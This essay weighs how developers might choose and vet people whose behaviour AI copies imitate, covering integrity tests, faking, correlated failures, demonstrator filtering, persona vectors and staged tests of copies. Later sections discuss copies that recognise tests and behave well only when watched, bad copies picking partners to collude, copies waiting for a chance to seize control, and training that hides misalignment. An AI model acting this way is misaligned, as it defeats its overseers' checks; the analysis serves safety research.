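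Rejecting everyone with a record would still miss most future offenders. The 7% of advisers with a record offend at five times the average rate, so they would account for about 35% of new misconduct. The other 65% would come from advisers with clean records, some of whom have never done anything wrong before and some of whom have never been caught.

A record can also reflect where somebody worked. Some firms had persistent misconduct while others had clean records, and at some of the largest firms, more than 15% of advisers had a record. An honest adviser at a bad firm might have followed a sales policy her managers designed. A developer should therefore compare a candidate with colleagues who had the same bosses and opportunities.

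Many employers seem willing to overlook a record. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found work in financial services again. A developer therefore can't assume from a successful career that earlier employers found nothing wrong, and has to check the record itself.

### Faking

Applicants can lie on any questionnaire. They can easily tell how an employer wants them to answer a question about stealing, although the purpose of a personality-based test is harder to guess. Faking matters especially when choosing templates, because the people most willing to fake are the ones a developer most wants to avoid.

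For ordinary jobs, faking doesn't seem to reduce validity much. Applicants have more reason to fake than employees who take a test for research, so widespread faking should lower validity among applicants. But in Van Iddekinge and colleagues' data, the average uncorrected correlation with job performance was 0.11 in studies that followed applicants and 0.12 across all studies. Ones and colleagues' estimates were higher for applicants, at 0.41 compared with 0.34 overall.

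Their results for misconduct are less reassuring. The 1992 report warns that studies measuring test scores and misconduct at the same time may overestimate how well a test predicts applicants' later misconduct. One reason could be faking, and another could be that employees who already steal have adopted attitudes that excuse it. Harris and colleagues complained that Van Iddekinge and colleagues hadn't fully presented the evidence that integrity tests resist faking, though test publishers have an interest in that conclusion.

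Faking can have little effect on a test's validity but a large effect on who gets the highest scores. Suppose that one applicant in ten fakes, that faking adds one standard deviation to a score, and that fakers would otherwise have scored the same as everyone else. The validity of a test would fall only from 0.30 to 0.29, but fakers would make up 33% of the top tenth of scorers and 56% of the top 1%. If fakers are also less honest than other applicants, as seems likely, picking the very highest scorers could be worse than picking at random from people with good scores.

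Using the test only to reject low scorers would be safer. If the developer drops the bottom half, fakers make up 16% of those who remain. She can then choose among them using evidence that is harder to fake, such as records and the accounts of former colleagues.

People applying to be a template would try much harder to fake their answers than people applying for a supermarket job. Ambitious candidates could pay for coaching and practise their answers for months. The results for guilt-proneness and Honesty-Humility may be particularly fragile, since the participants in those experiments had nothing to gain from looking honest on the questionnaire and so probably answered more candidly than applicants would.

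### From ordinary jobs to great power

Nearly all of this evidence is about ordinary people and ordinary misconduct. Of the 665 validities that Ones and colleagues collected, 503 came from service industries, mostly retailers such as supermarkets and discount chains. The cheating experiments used students and members of the public, who could gain a few euros by cheating. Financial advisers are somewhat more like the people a developer might copy, because they manage other people's savings, but they still answer to managers and regulators.

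An honest cashier might behave differently in charge of a ministry, where she would have more to gain from misconduct and fewer people could stop her. The misconduct would also be different, such as steering contracts to friends, punishing critics or refusing to leave office. Suppose misconduct in ordinary jobs has a correlation of 0.5 with misconduct in positions of great power. A test that predicts ordinary misconduct with a validity of 0.32, and measures nothing else related to how people use power, would then predict misconduct in those positions with a validity of only 0.16.

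Some evidence suggests that small acts of dishonesty predict larger ones. The Indian nurses who reported suspiciously high dice rolls were absent from work more often. Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which the share of dishonest people stayed fairly stable when researchers raised the stakes substantially. But laboratory stakes are still tiny compared with control of a company or a country.

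Ones and colleagues suggested two reasons why integrity tests might appear less valid in more complex jobs. People in these jobs may be better at hiding their attitudes, which would make the tests less accurate. Their dishonesty may also be harder to detect, so the tests would look less accurate than they are. Both reasons seem likely to apply to powerful people, and it would be hard to tell the two effects apart.

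These tests may also measure the wrong trait. Someone can be truthful, return money that isn't hers and feel terrible about scratching a car, yet be convinced that everyone would be better off if she made all the decisions. She could answer every question on an integrity test honestly and pass. The Honesty-Humility scale comes closest to detecting her because it covers modesty and greed. But wanting control is different from wanting money or admiration.

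To validate a test on powerful people, researchers would need to give it to them before they gained power and then find out how they used that power. They would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.15. They might find that many among mayors, judges or senior civil servants, whose conduct auditors and courts sometimes examine. Heads of government are far fewer and seldom take honesty tests before they come to power.

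## How much a screen helps when one person is copied many times

The number of untrustworthy people who pass a test depends on the test's validity, on the base rate, which is the share of the pool that has the fault before any screening, and on how many candidates the developer can reject. Copying one person many times changes how much harm each mistake does.

### From validity to error rates

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought employers were too pessimistic about weak tests. A test with a validity of 0.50 was only 13% as good as a perfect one by a common measure of efficiency. Taylor and Russell asked instead what share of the people hired would be satisfactory. Suppose half of a firm's present employees are satisfactory, and it hires the top 30% of applicants on a test with a validity of 0.50. Then 74%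 of the new employees will be satisfactory. If the firm can hire only the top 10%, the figure rises to 84%.

The same method works for trustworthiness. Suppose 5% of the pool is untrustworthy and a developer keeps the top 10% on a test with a validity of 0.30. If test scores and trustworthiness are jointly normal, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the untrustworthy people are those below −1.645 on trustworthiness, and the developer keeps everyone above 1.28 on the test.

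People with a test score of x have an average trustworthiness of 0.30x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.30²) = 0.954. The chance that one of them is untrustworthy is therefore

Φ((−1.645 − 0.30x) / 0.954)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. Someone who only just passes, with a score of 1.28, has a 1.7% chance of being untrustworthy. For someone with a score of 2.5, the chance is 0.6%. Averaging over everyone above the cutoff gives 1.2%:

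(1 / 0.10) × ∫ φ(x) Φ((−1.645 − 0.30x) / 0.954) dx, from x = 1.28 upwards, ≈ 0.012

With a validity of 0.15, the same steps give 2.7%. Taylor and Russell's printed tables match these results. When 95% of the pool is satisfactory and an employer keeps the top 10%, the tables give 99% satisfactory for a validity of 0.30 and 97% for 0.15. Going from 95% to 99% cuts the share of unsatisfactory people by about three quarters.

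The table shows the share of untrustworthy people among those kept, starting from 5%.

| Candidates kept | Validity 0.15 | Validity 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 5% |
| Top half | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Top 10% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Top 1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

A developer should probably plan on the figures for 0.15, since a test that predicts ordinary misconduct at about 0.30 may do only half as well for people with great power.

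Even those figures could be too optimistic if some people fake the test. A pool of 1,000 candidates contains 50 untrustworthy people. Suppose five of them can fake the test well enough to reach the top 100. About one of the other 45 also gets through, so roughly 6% of the people kept are untrustworthy, slightly more than the 5% expected with no test.

### Rarer faults and filtered pools

If the fault is rarer, fewer bad people get through. The next table again assumes that the developer keeps the top 10%.

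| Untrustworthy people in the pool | Left with validity 0.15 | Left with validity 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.45% | 0.15% |

With a validity of 0.30, the test cuts the share of untrustworthy people by a factor of 2.6 when the base rate is 20% and by a factor of nearly 7 when it is 1%. The cut is larger at 1% because, in the bell-curve model, the worst 1% are more extreme than the worst 20% and so tend to score lower. If untrustworthy people are a separate type who pass the test at a fixed rate, they are no easier to spot when they are rarer. If that type passes as often as the worst 5% do in the bell-curve model, the screen would cut a base rate of 1% to about 0.23%.

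Nobody knows what fraction of people would abuse great power, and this base rate could easily matter more than the test. Choosing at random from a pool in which 1% of people are untrustworthy is safer than choosing from the top 10% of scorers in a pool in which 5% are, even if the test has a validity of 0.30.

A screen is weaker if earlier selection has already narrowed the range of trustworthiness (range restriction). Suppose the spread of trustworthiness among successful people is 0.74 times that in the population, the same ratio as for drive among the top 1% of achievers. A test with a validity of 0.30 in the population would then have a validity of about 0.23 among successful people. If 5% of them are untrustworthy, 1.8% of those the developer keeps will be, compared with 1.2% if the validity had stayed at 0.30.

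Earlier selection may also have changed the base rate. If it removed enough bad people to leave only 2%, the weaker test would reduce this to 0.6%, and the developer would still be better off. If it favoured people willing to cheat, she would face both a higher base rate and a weaker test.

### Spies and polygraphs

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of screening for a very rare fault, in which a government agency gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. The test in the example has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time.

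| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the sensitive setting, the agency has to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who fail, or about one in 200. With the lenient setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but still misses most of the spies. The committee's report found neither setting acceptable.

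A real polygraph would probably do worse. The committee thought an accuracy index of 0.90 was higher than the research supported. Its public statement, the National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), makes clear that the example also assumes no spy uses countermeasures (tricks to beat the test). Most hiring tests are weaker still. In the bell-curve model with 5% untrustworthy people, a validity of 0.30 corresponds to an accuracy index of only about 0.68.

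Doctors also screen for uncommon diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test for people who screen positive. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has none. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several kinds of test, but found no serious studies of such combinations. The benefit would depend on whether the tests misclassify the same people. If a developer averages two tests that each have a validity of 0.30 and unrelated errors, and again keeps the top 10% of a pool in which 5% of people are untrustworthy, about 0.5% of those kept are untrustworthy. If the two tests correlate at 0.6, as two similar questionnaires might, the figure is about 0.9%.

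### The cost of each kind of mistake

The sensitive setting would suit a developer looking for a template much better than it suits the agency. The agency can't easily sack or investigate the 1,598 loyal people who fail, many of whom it needs. A developer who wants only one person can ignore everyone who fails and choose from the 8,394 who pass, two of whom are spies. That lowers her chance of picking a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,200. Far fewer people fail at the lenient setting, but it lowers the chance only to about one in 1,245.

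She could make the screen strict enough to fail half of the loyal employees. If loyal employees' and spies' results follow bell curves of the same width, this would catch about 96% of the spies and leave her with a roughly one in 14,000 chance of picking a spy.

False alarms still lower the skill of the person she picks. Suppose the test is unrelated to skill and she picks the most skilled person who passes. The best of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in skill, and the best of the 100 who pass a strict screen is 2.5 above it, which is a modest loss. But if only 20 people are qualified and two pass, the expected skill of her pick drops from 1.9 to 0.6. A strict screen therefore suits a developer with a large pool.

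False alarms may also mainly affect one kind of person. The National Research Council describes evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the same polygraph responses as liars. A developer who rejected everyone who looked nervous might copy only people who are comfortable with officials.

Failing to detect a fault costs the developer far more than it costs an employer, because every copy has it. Suppose an untrustworthy worker does £200,000 of damage on average. Raising a test's validity from 0.15 to 0.30 cuts the chance of choosing one from 2.7% to 1.2%, which is worth about £3,000 for an ordinary hire. If the developer will copy the person 1,000 times, and each copy does as much damage as the original would, the same improvement is worth about £3 million. She can therefore afford months of investigation that no ordinary employer would pay for.

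### A firm of 1,000 people and 1,000 copies

Suppose an employer fills 1,000 posts with people who passed the screen that leaves 1.2% untrustworthy. It should expect about 12 untrustworthy employees, though the number will usually be between 5 and 19. Nearly all their colleagues are trustworthy and can check an invoice, refuse an order or report what they have seen.

A developer who fills the same posts with copies of one screened template also gets 12 bad workers on average, but she has a 98.8% chance of getting none and a 1.2% chance of getting 1,000. If the template is dishonest, so are the accountant, the auditor who checks the accounts and the official who handles complaints about the auditor. A mild version of this arrangement already exists. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude AI models should behave, covers cases where one instance of Claude gives instructions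 to others.

The developer could also use 50 templates and copy each 20 times. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.988⁵⁰, or 55%, so there is a 45% chance that at least one is bad. A bad majority would need at least 26 bad templates, and the chance of that is negligible if the templates are independent.

| Number of templates | Chance that at least one is bad | Chance that most are bad |
|---|---|---|
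| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 45% | About 1 in 10³⁶ |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Effectively zero |

### When each arrangement is safer

Using many templates is safer if harm requires a majority. Suppose the copies run a pension fund, and moving its money requires more than half of their votes. If all the copies come from one template, there is a 1.2% chance that the template is bad and its copies win every vote. With three templates that have equal numbers of copies, the chance that copies of bad templates hold a majority is about 0.043%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few templates.

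Using one template is safer than using many if a single bad copy could cause the harm. Suppose each copy works alone in a laboratory and any of them could release a dangerous virus. The chance that at least one copy is untrustworthy is 1.2% with one template and 45% with 50. If the test has a validity of only 0.15, these figures rise to 2.7% and 75%. A developer who needs only one person can also apply a stricter cutoff and spend more on investigating that person.

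But this advantage assumes that a trustworthy person's copies never release the virus. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, perhaps because of an unusual provocation, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will do it within the year. No screen can make this arrangement safe, so it would be better not to give each copy that power.

Organisations often require two people to approve anything dangerous, which is useless if both are copies of the same person. If there are 50 templates and each pair combines copies of two different templates at random, the chance that both members of a given pair are bad is about one in 7,000. If bad copies can choose their partners, they can form a bad pair whenever at least two of the 50 templates are bad, and the chance of that is 12%. The developer should therefore assign the pairs herself.

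If harm adds up, as when each bad worker steals £1,000 a year, the expected loss is the same in every arrangement, but using many templates makes the loss more predictable. A company can budget for 12 thieves, but it might not survive 1,000 thieves copied from one person.

A fault that all the copies share may at least be easier to discover. Suppose each thief has a 1% chance of getting caught in a given year. The firm with 12 bad employees has an 11% chance of catching at least one that year. The developer with 1,000 bad copies should expect to catch about ten, and can then switch off all 1,000. Having more copies doesn't help detect a person who would behave well until she had a real chance to seize control. None of her copies would give an early warning, and they might all make the same decision when the chance came.

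### Copies that fail together

The figures for many templates hold only if the templates fail independently. In that case, even with a screen so poor that 6% of the people who pass are untrustworthy, the chance that most of 50 templates are bad is less than one in a billion billion. A bad majority is likely only if the failures have a common cause. For example, an organised group might coach dozens of its members through the test, or a flaw in the underlying AI model might affect every copy, whoever the template was.

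*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models the second kind of problem for three AI agents that vote on an answer. It assumes that some of each agent's failures come from a shared cause that makes all three fail at once, and that the rest are independent. Suppose there are three templates, and a tenth of each one's 1.2% risk comes from a shared cause. The shared part contributes 0.12% and the independent part about 0.035%, so the chance of a bad majority is about 0.15%, compared with 0.04% if all the risk were independent. Using 50 templates would remove the independent part but leave the 0.12%. Extra agents also can't protect against a failure in whatever counts the votes.

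The shared fraction could be much larger than a tenth. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. If two agents each failed a tenth of the time, independently of each other, both would fail on only about 5% of such missions. Some of the shared failures may have occurred because the second agent depended on the first one's work. But using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, so sharing a model does seem to matter. Once the models were different, choosing them from different companies made no further significant difference.

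Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Developers would presumably want to build copies on the most accurate models, which are the most likely to make the same mistakes.

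*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared fault than they look. Two sensible forecasters who both give a coin a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, because neither can know the result.

Shared errors make it harder for copies to check each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model writes software, defends it and tests it, it will tend to miss the same flaws at every stage. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. An auditor copied from a dishonest accountant might be worse, since it could recognise fraud and approve it anyway.

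*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even quite different agents can fail together if they rely on the same bad information. If the copies of fifty honest templates all read the same forged report, they could vote unanimously for a disastrous policy.

These studies measured mistakes rather than dishonesty, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence of correlated failures in systems people use. So it is unclear how far copies of 50 different people would share a character fault. If the weak results for digital twins are a guide, they might share a lot, and 50 templates would give much less protection than the table suggests.

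Copying could also concentrate risk across an economy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that when many decision-makers use the same scoring rule, society can do worse than it would with noisier, independent judgements, even if each decision-maker chooses sensibly. If one person scored highest on every integrity test, every company might reasonably want to copy her. Each would face only a small risk that she was untrustworthy, but if she was, they would all have the same problem at once.

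## Filtering behaviour and testing the copy instead of judging the person

A developer who can't reliably judge a person's character can instead check the examples the person supplies and drop the bad ones, or train the copy and watch how it behaves. AI companies already check examples, because the people who write them are mostly demonstrators, hired for particular tasks.

### How AI companies choose demonstrators

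The best-documented case is several years old. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI chose the people who helped train InstructGPT, an early model that followed users' instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and it chose them on four criteria:

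- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of several answers to the same request
- how well they answered sensitive requests themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average score of 6 for the written answers, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement.

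These checks mostly tested judgement and tact. None of them tested for dishonesty or a wish for control, and a manipulative person may also know how to write a kind answer to someone in distress. That seems reasonable for demonstrators, since the researchers could read their work. The training set for written answers contained about 12,700 requests, or roughly 320 per contractor if they shared the work equally, so no single contractor's character was likely to dominate it.

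The same contractors could also supply quite different data depending on their instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of this kind of training, describes similar screening elsewhere, where developers keep labellers who agree with one another and with experts. This selects labellers who are more like the experts, including in any faults the experts have.

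Much less is public about later recruitment. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers hire and select annotators, found no further information for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. AI companies now also pay bankers, lawyers, doctors and programmers to write training examples. These examples are harder to check because fewer people can tell, for instance, an excellent legal argument from a plausible one.

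A company can test a specialist's skill directly, by asking a banker to build a financial model or running a programmer's code. A professional licence is also evidence of skill, and it is slight evidence of good character because regulators can withdraw it for misconduct. But the data on financial advisers suggest that a clean record is weak evidence of honesty.

Checking experts' work is probably a better way to catch those who skimp on their examples than giving them a personality test. If a doctor fakes 50 answers and a second doctor independently redoes a random 5% of the cases, the second doctor has a 92% chance of redoing at least one of the fakes.

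### An ideal professional instead of a real one

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, and names no real person as a template. An imaginary professional can't have volunteered to gain influence, won a promotion by gambling or hidden her past, so this approach avoids several of the problems with choosing real people.

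However, the model still has to work out how such a professional would act, and it can draw only on what it has learned about real and fictional professionals. The people who write the constitution choose her virtues, so their character matters too.

An imitation of an ideal professional is also harder to check for accuracy than a copy of a real person. Cohen's test for a copy was to ask what the real humans would do if called in to choose. A developer can apply this test when a copy of a particular judge releases a confidential document, by asking the judge whether she would have done the same. But if Claude releases one and two Anthropic employees disagree about what an ideal professional would have done, they have no such person to ask.

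Training a model to be a good assistant seems to change its measured personality. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered every tested model's scores for the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. But a model, like a job applicant, may learn which answers look good without changing how it would act.

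### Estimating who is good at what

In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), Beliaev, Shih and colleagues built a learner that estimates how much to rely on each demonstrator. Its training data must identify who gave each demonstration, but needs no labels for who is skilled or which attempts succeeded.

When there is a fixed list of possible actions, the method assumes that each demonstrator sometimes follows the best policy and otherwise picks at random:

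P(action) = ρ × P\*(action) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions)

Here P\* is the best policy and ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in that situation. To calculate ρ, the algorithm gives each situation a list of numbers for the skills it requires and each demonstrator a list for the skills she has. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results to get x, and sets ρ to 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which lies between 0 and 1.

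For example, a negotiator might score 1 for haggling and −1 for contract law. In a discussion of price, haggling has a weight of 2 and law has a weight of 0, so her total is 2 and her expertise is 0.88. In a dispute over wording, the weights are reversed, so her total is −2 and her expertise is 0.12. If each situation offers four actions and one is right, she chooses the right one 91% of the time in the discussion of price and 34% in the dispute.

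The algorithm starts without any of these numbers. It adjusts its estimates of the best policy and everyone's skills together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. In practice, this gives more weight to people whose actions fit a common pattern. If nine lawyers nearly always strike out a certain clause and a tenth does something different each time, the best explanation is that striking it out is right and the tenth lawyer is unreliable.

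This learner beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and 60% at most. One test used data from six people of varying skill who had steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven selections of that data, the learner succeeded 66% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the strongest ordinary imitator. In another test, it ranked five groups of chess players in the correct order of strength without seeing their ratings. In both tests, the learner assigned each person a single level of expertise for all situations. Letting that level vary by situation helped only in a simulated test with specialists.

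The method is less suited to bad character, because it treats faults as random errors, and a self-serving person's "errors" consistently favour that person. If one lawyer in ten slips in clauses that benefit herself, the algorithm will probably give those clauses little weight, but if eight do it, the clauses will look like the best policy and the two honest lawyers will look incompetent. The method also can't detect a motive that none of them acted on, because it leaves no trace in the data.

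Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied a similar idea in *The Expertise Problem*, for systems that learn from people's ratings. When the system asked the most reliable teacher each question instead of a random one, its score on a simulated walking task rose from 259 to 890. The teachers were simulated too, and the researchers had set how reliable each one was, which nobody knows for real people. The researchers also define expertise as reliably judging by one's own preferences, so someone who consistently preferred cruelty would count as an excellent teacher.

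### Scoring people by their effect on a group

Developers sometimes know how well a group did but not who was responsible. The short paper *Who to imitate* gives the example of traffic data scored by the number of incidents. Its method estimates how likely each driver is to cause incidents, then imitates only the safe drivers. A longer paper, *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024), sets out the mathematics and tests the method.

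The method gives each person an Exchange Value, which is the average score of groups that include her minus the average score of groups of the same size that don't. For example, suppose four officials, Ana, Ben, Cath and Dan, handle complaints in pairs, and each pair's score is the number of cases out of ten it settles fairly. Pairs without Dan settle nine fairly and pairs with him settle five. Dan's Exchange Value is 5 − 9 = −4. Ana's is (9 + 9 + 5)/3 − (9 + 5 + 5)/3 = 1.33, and Ben's and Cath's are the same. The learner then imitates only people whose value is above a threshold the developer chooses.

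Filtering by Exchange Value keeps the examples of how the honest officials deal with a colleague like Dan, while the AI imitates only the honest official in each pair. Discarding every pair with a low score would be simpler, but it would remove half of the data, including all of those examples.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the two filters with imitating everybody. In the cooking game, two players prepare soup together. In the resource game, players draw on a shared pool, and the score is how much is left at the end.

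| Data | Imitate everyone | Keep good groups | Keep good individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, small kitchen, a quarter of players are saboteurs | 41 | 65 | 104 |
| Cooking, ring-shaped kitchen, a quarter are saboteurs | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Cooking, small kitchen, human players | 153 | 163 | 171 |
| Cooking, ring-shaped kitchen, human players | 105 | 102 | 115 |
| Shared resource, 12 simulated players | 2,694 | 5,324 | 10,577 |

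Choosing which individuals to imitate helped most when some simulated players were deliberately bad. It helped less with human players, perhaps because few of them were trying to play badly. The human data were also anonymous, and each person got a new label in every game, so the researchers had to group players by how they played and estimate a value for each group.

The result depends heavily on the score. If the officials' score counted closed cases instead of fair ones, Dan might have the highest value, because he closes cases by bullying people into dropping them. The method would then favour him, as a badly designed promotion tournament would. Luck also affects the result, because the value of somebody who appears in only a few groups is very uncertain. In the resource game, the researchers imitated only the top tenth of players. With real people and little data, a cutoff that high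 would pick many who had just been lucky.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that people behave similarly across situations, and leave relaxing that assumption to future work. An official who is fair until he runs the whole office would have a good Exchange Value, so the copy would learn from him.

### Persona vectors

Another approach looks at how the model responds to the data. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers need only a plain description of a trait to extract its vector. They use the description to generate answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract the model's average activity on the second set from its average activity on the first.

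Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example with such a vector v:

score = v · [a(recorded answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Here a( ) is the model's internal activity on an answer, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results. A real model's activity has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activity is (3, 2) on a negotiator's email and (1, 1) on the email the model would have written, the difference is (2, 1) and the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A positive score means the negotiator's email shows more of the trait than the model's own, so training on it should push the model towards the trait.

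Kowal and colleagues tested several such methods on data sets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained model substantially less "evil", as rated by another AI model. Training on only the worst 10–20% could make it more "evil" than training on everything, so a small share of the examples can cause much of the harm.

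Another test used a real collection of conversations written by people, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. A simpler version of the formula, which leaves out the model's own answer, picked the safest 5% of the data. Training on that 5% gave the same instruction score of 67 and an evil score of only 0.8. But this quick filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among wrong answers to maths problems, which look nothing like evil.

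Unlike the other methods, persona vectors might react to a motive that never showed in anyone's actions, because they measure what the model associates with a text. If the model associates a negotiator's style with ambition, her emails could score highly for ambition even though she never asked for power. The score would be useful even if she isn't ambitious, since her copy will act on what the model associates with her writing. An ambitious person whose emails look ordinary would get a low score. Her copy might be safer than she is, unless the developer later adds data that reveal her ambition.

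In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) show how much these scores can miss. They trained a model on false versions of twelve news events, one at a time, using two kinds of data. For one, they told a model to state the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed these prompts before training, so both sets contained only questions and answers that looked harmless.

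Data from the model ordered to state a falsehood caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Persona vectors showed more dishonesty and manipulativeness in both kinds of false data than in true answers, but the levels were about the same for both kinds, so they didn't indicate which would do more damage. Filters for harmful content did even worse, flagging at most 2.2% of any false data set, although they caught 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

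Persona vectors also measure only the traits someone thought to look for. A developer who checks for cruelty and dishonesty may miss a desire for control.

Even an honest expert might supply damaging data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, a model that stated falsehoods became more misaligned the more it still believed the true versions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that, to the model, a true update that contradicts its beliefs looks the same as a falsehood. A doctor who writes answers based on a surprising new trial could therefore affect the model's character without writing anything untrue. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test true updates, so this is still a conjecture.

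Adding good examples may work better than filtering out bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing discussion of AI from the training text brought only marginal benefits once the researchers had added artificial positive examples. A developer worried about her negotiator's ambition could add a few hundred examples of the negotiator declining authority, though she would first have to be sure she wants the copy to decline it.

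### Testing the copy

A copy is much easier to test than a job candidate. A developer can put a copy in charge of a simulated bank with an unguarded account and see what it does, whereas a real bank can't hand a candidate its money to find out whether she steals it. The developer can then reset the copy so that it remembers nothing and try a larger sum, or change one detail at a time, such as whether an auditor is due next week. The developer can also stage situations that almost no candidate has ever faced, such as running a country during a disputed election.

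Testing the copy also covers faults that checking the person could not reveal, such as ambition the model added because it associates ambition with skill.

The tests should put the copy in realistic situations, because asking it what it would do may not reveal much. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) conclude that people's hypothetical choices about risk don't predict their actual ones, and the same may be true of a copy.

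If a copy resists 3,000 test temptations in a row, and they are a fair sample of those it will meet in use, the developer can be 95% confident that it gives in less than 0.1% of the time. Even this may not be enough if there are many copies. If 1,000 copies each face one temptation a week, they will face 52,000 a year, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 52 failures.

A more serious problem is that models may recognise tests, since a simulated bank might be too tidy or an unguarded account too convenient. If a copy behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Even a perfectly faithful copy could do this, because a cunning person would also suspect a trap.

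The table shows the chance that a copy is bad after it has passed every test, assuming that 5% of copies are bad to begin with and that good copies never fail. Bad copies that recognise the tests always pass them, and other bad copies give in to 1% of temptations.

| Share of bad copies that recognise the tests | After 300 tests | After 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26% | Practically zero |
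| 10% | 0.75% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If some bad copies recognise the tests, running more tests soon stops helping, and the developer should work on making the tests harder to recognise. A hiring test with a validity of 0.30 reduced the same 5% to 1.2% when the developer kept the top tenth of candidates. Testing the copy does better than the hiring test only if fewer than about 23% of bad copies recognise the tests, and nobody knows the true share.

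The developer can also combine the two kinds of check. If screening people first leaves only 1.2% of copies bad, and 10% of the bad copies recognise the tests, then 3,000 tests reduce the risk to about 0.12%. This assumes that people who can fool the hiring test aren't especially likely to have copies that recognise staged temptations, which seems optimistic.

A developer also has to decide what to do with copies that fail. Suppose she has 1,000 copies, 50 of them bad, and five of the bad ones recognise the tests and pass. If she discards the 45 that fail, five of the remaining 955 are bad, or about 0.5%. If she retrains the 45 instead, 30 might become honest while 15 only learn to spot the tests. She would then have 20 bad copies among 1,000, or 2%, all of which pass. Discarding failures is therefore safer, although it leaves her with no copies of a valuable person if all of that person's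 copies fail.

Some evidence suggests that training can hide a fault in this way. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) on models that narrow training had made misaligned. Mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data. So a developer who adds good examples to correct a negotiator's ambition should test the copy in negotiations as well as in unrelated situations.

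### Narrow tasks, selected traits and mixtures

Developers can also copy less than a whole person. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that some uses require perfect imitation, while in others it may be enough to match a person's behaviour loosely or achieve the same result. Copying less of a person leaves out some of her faults, but can also leave out some of her skill.

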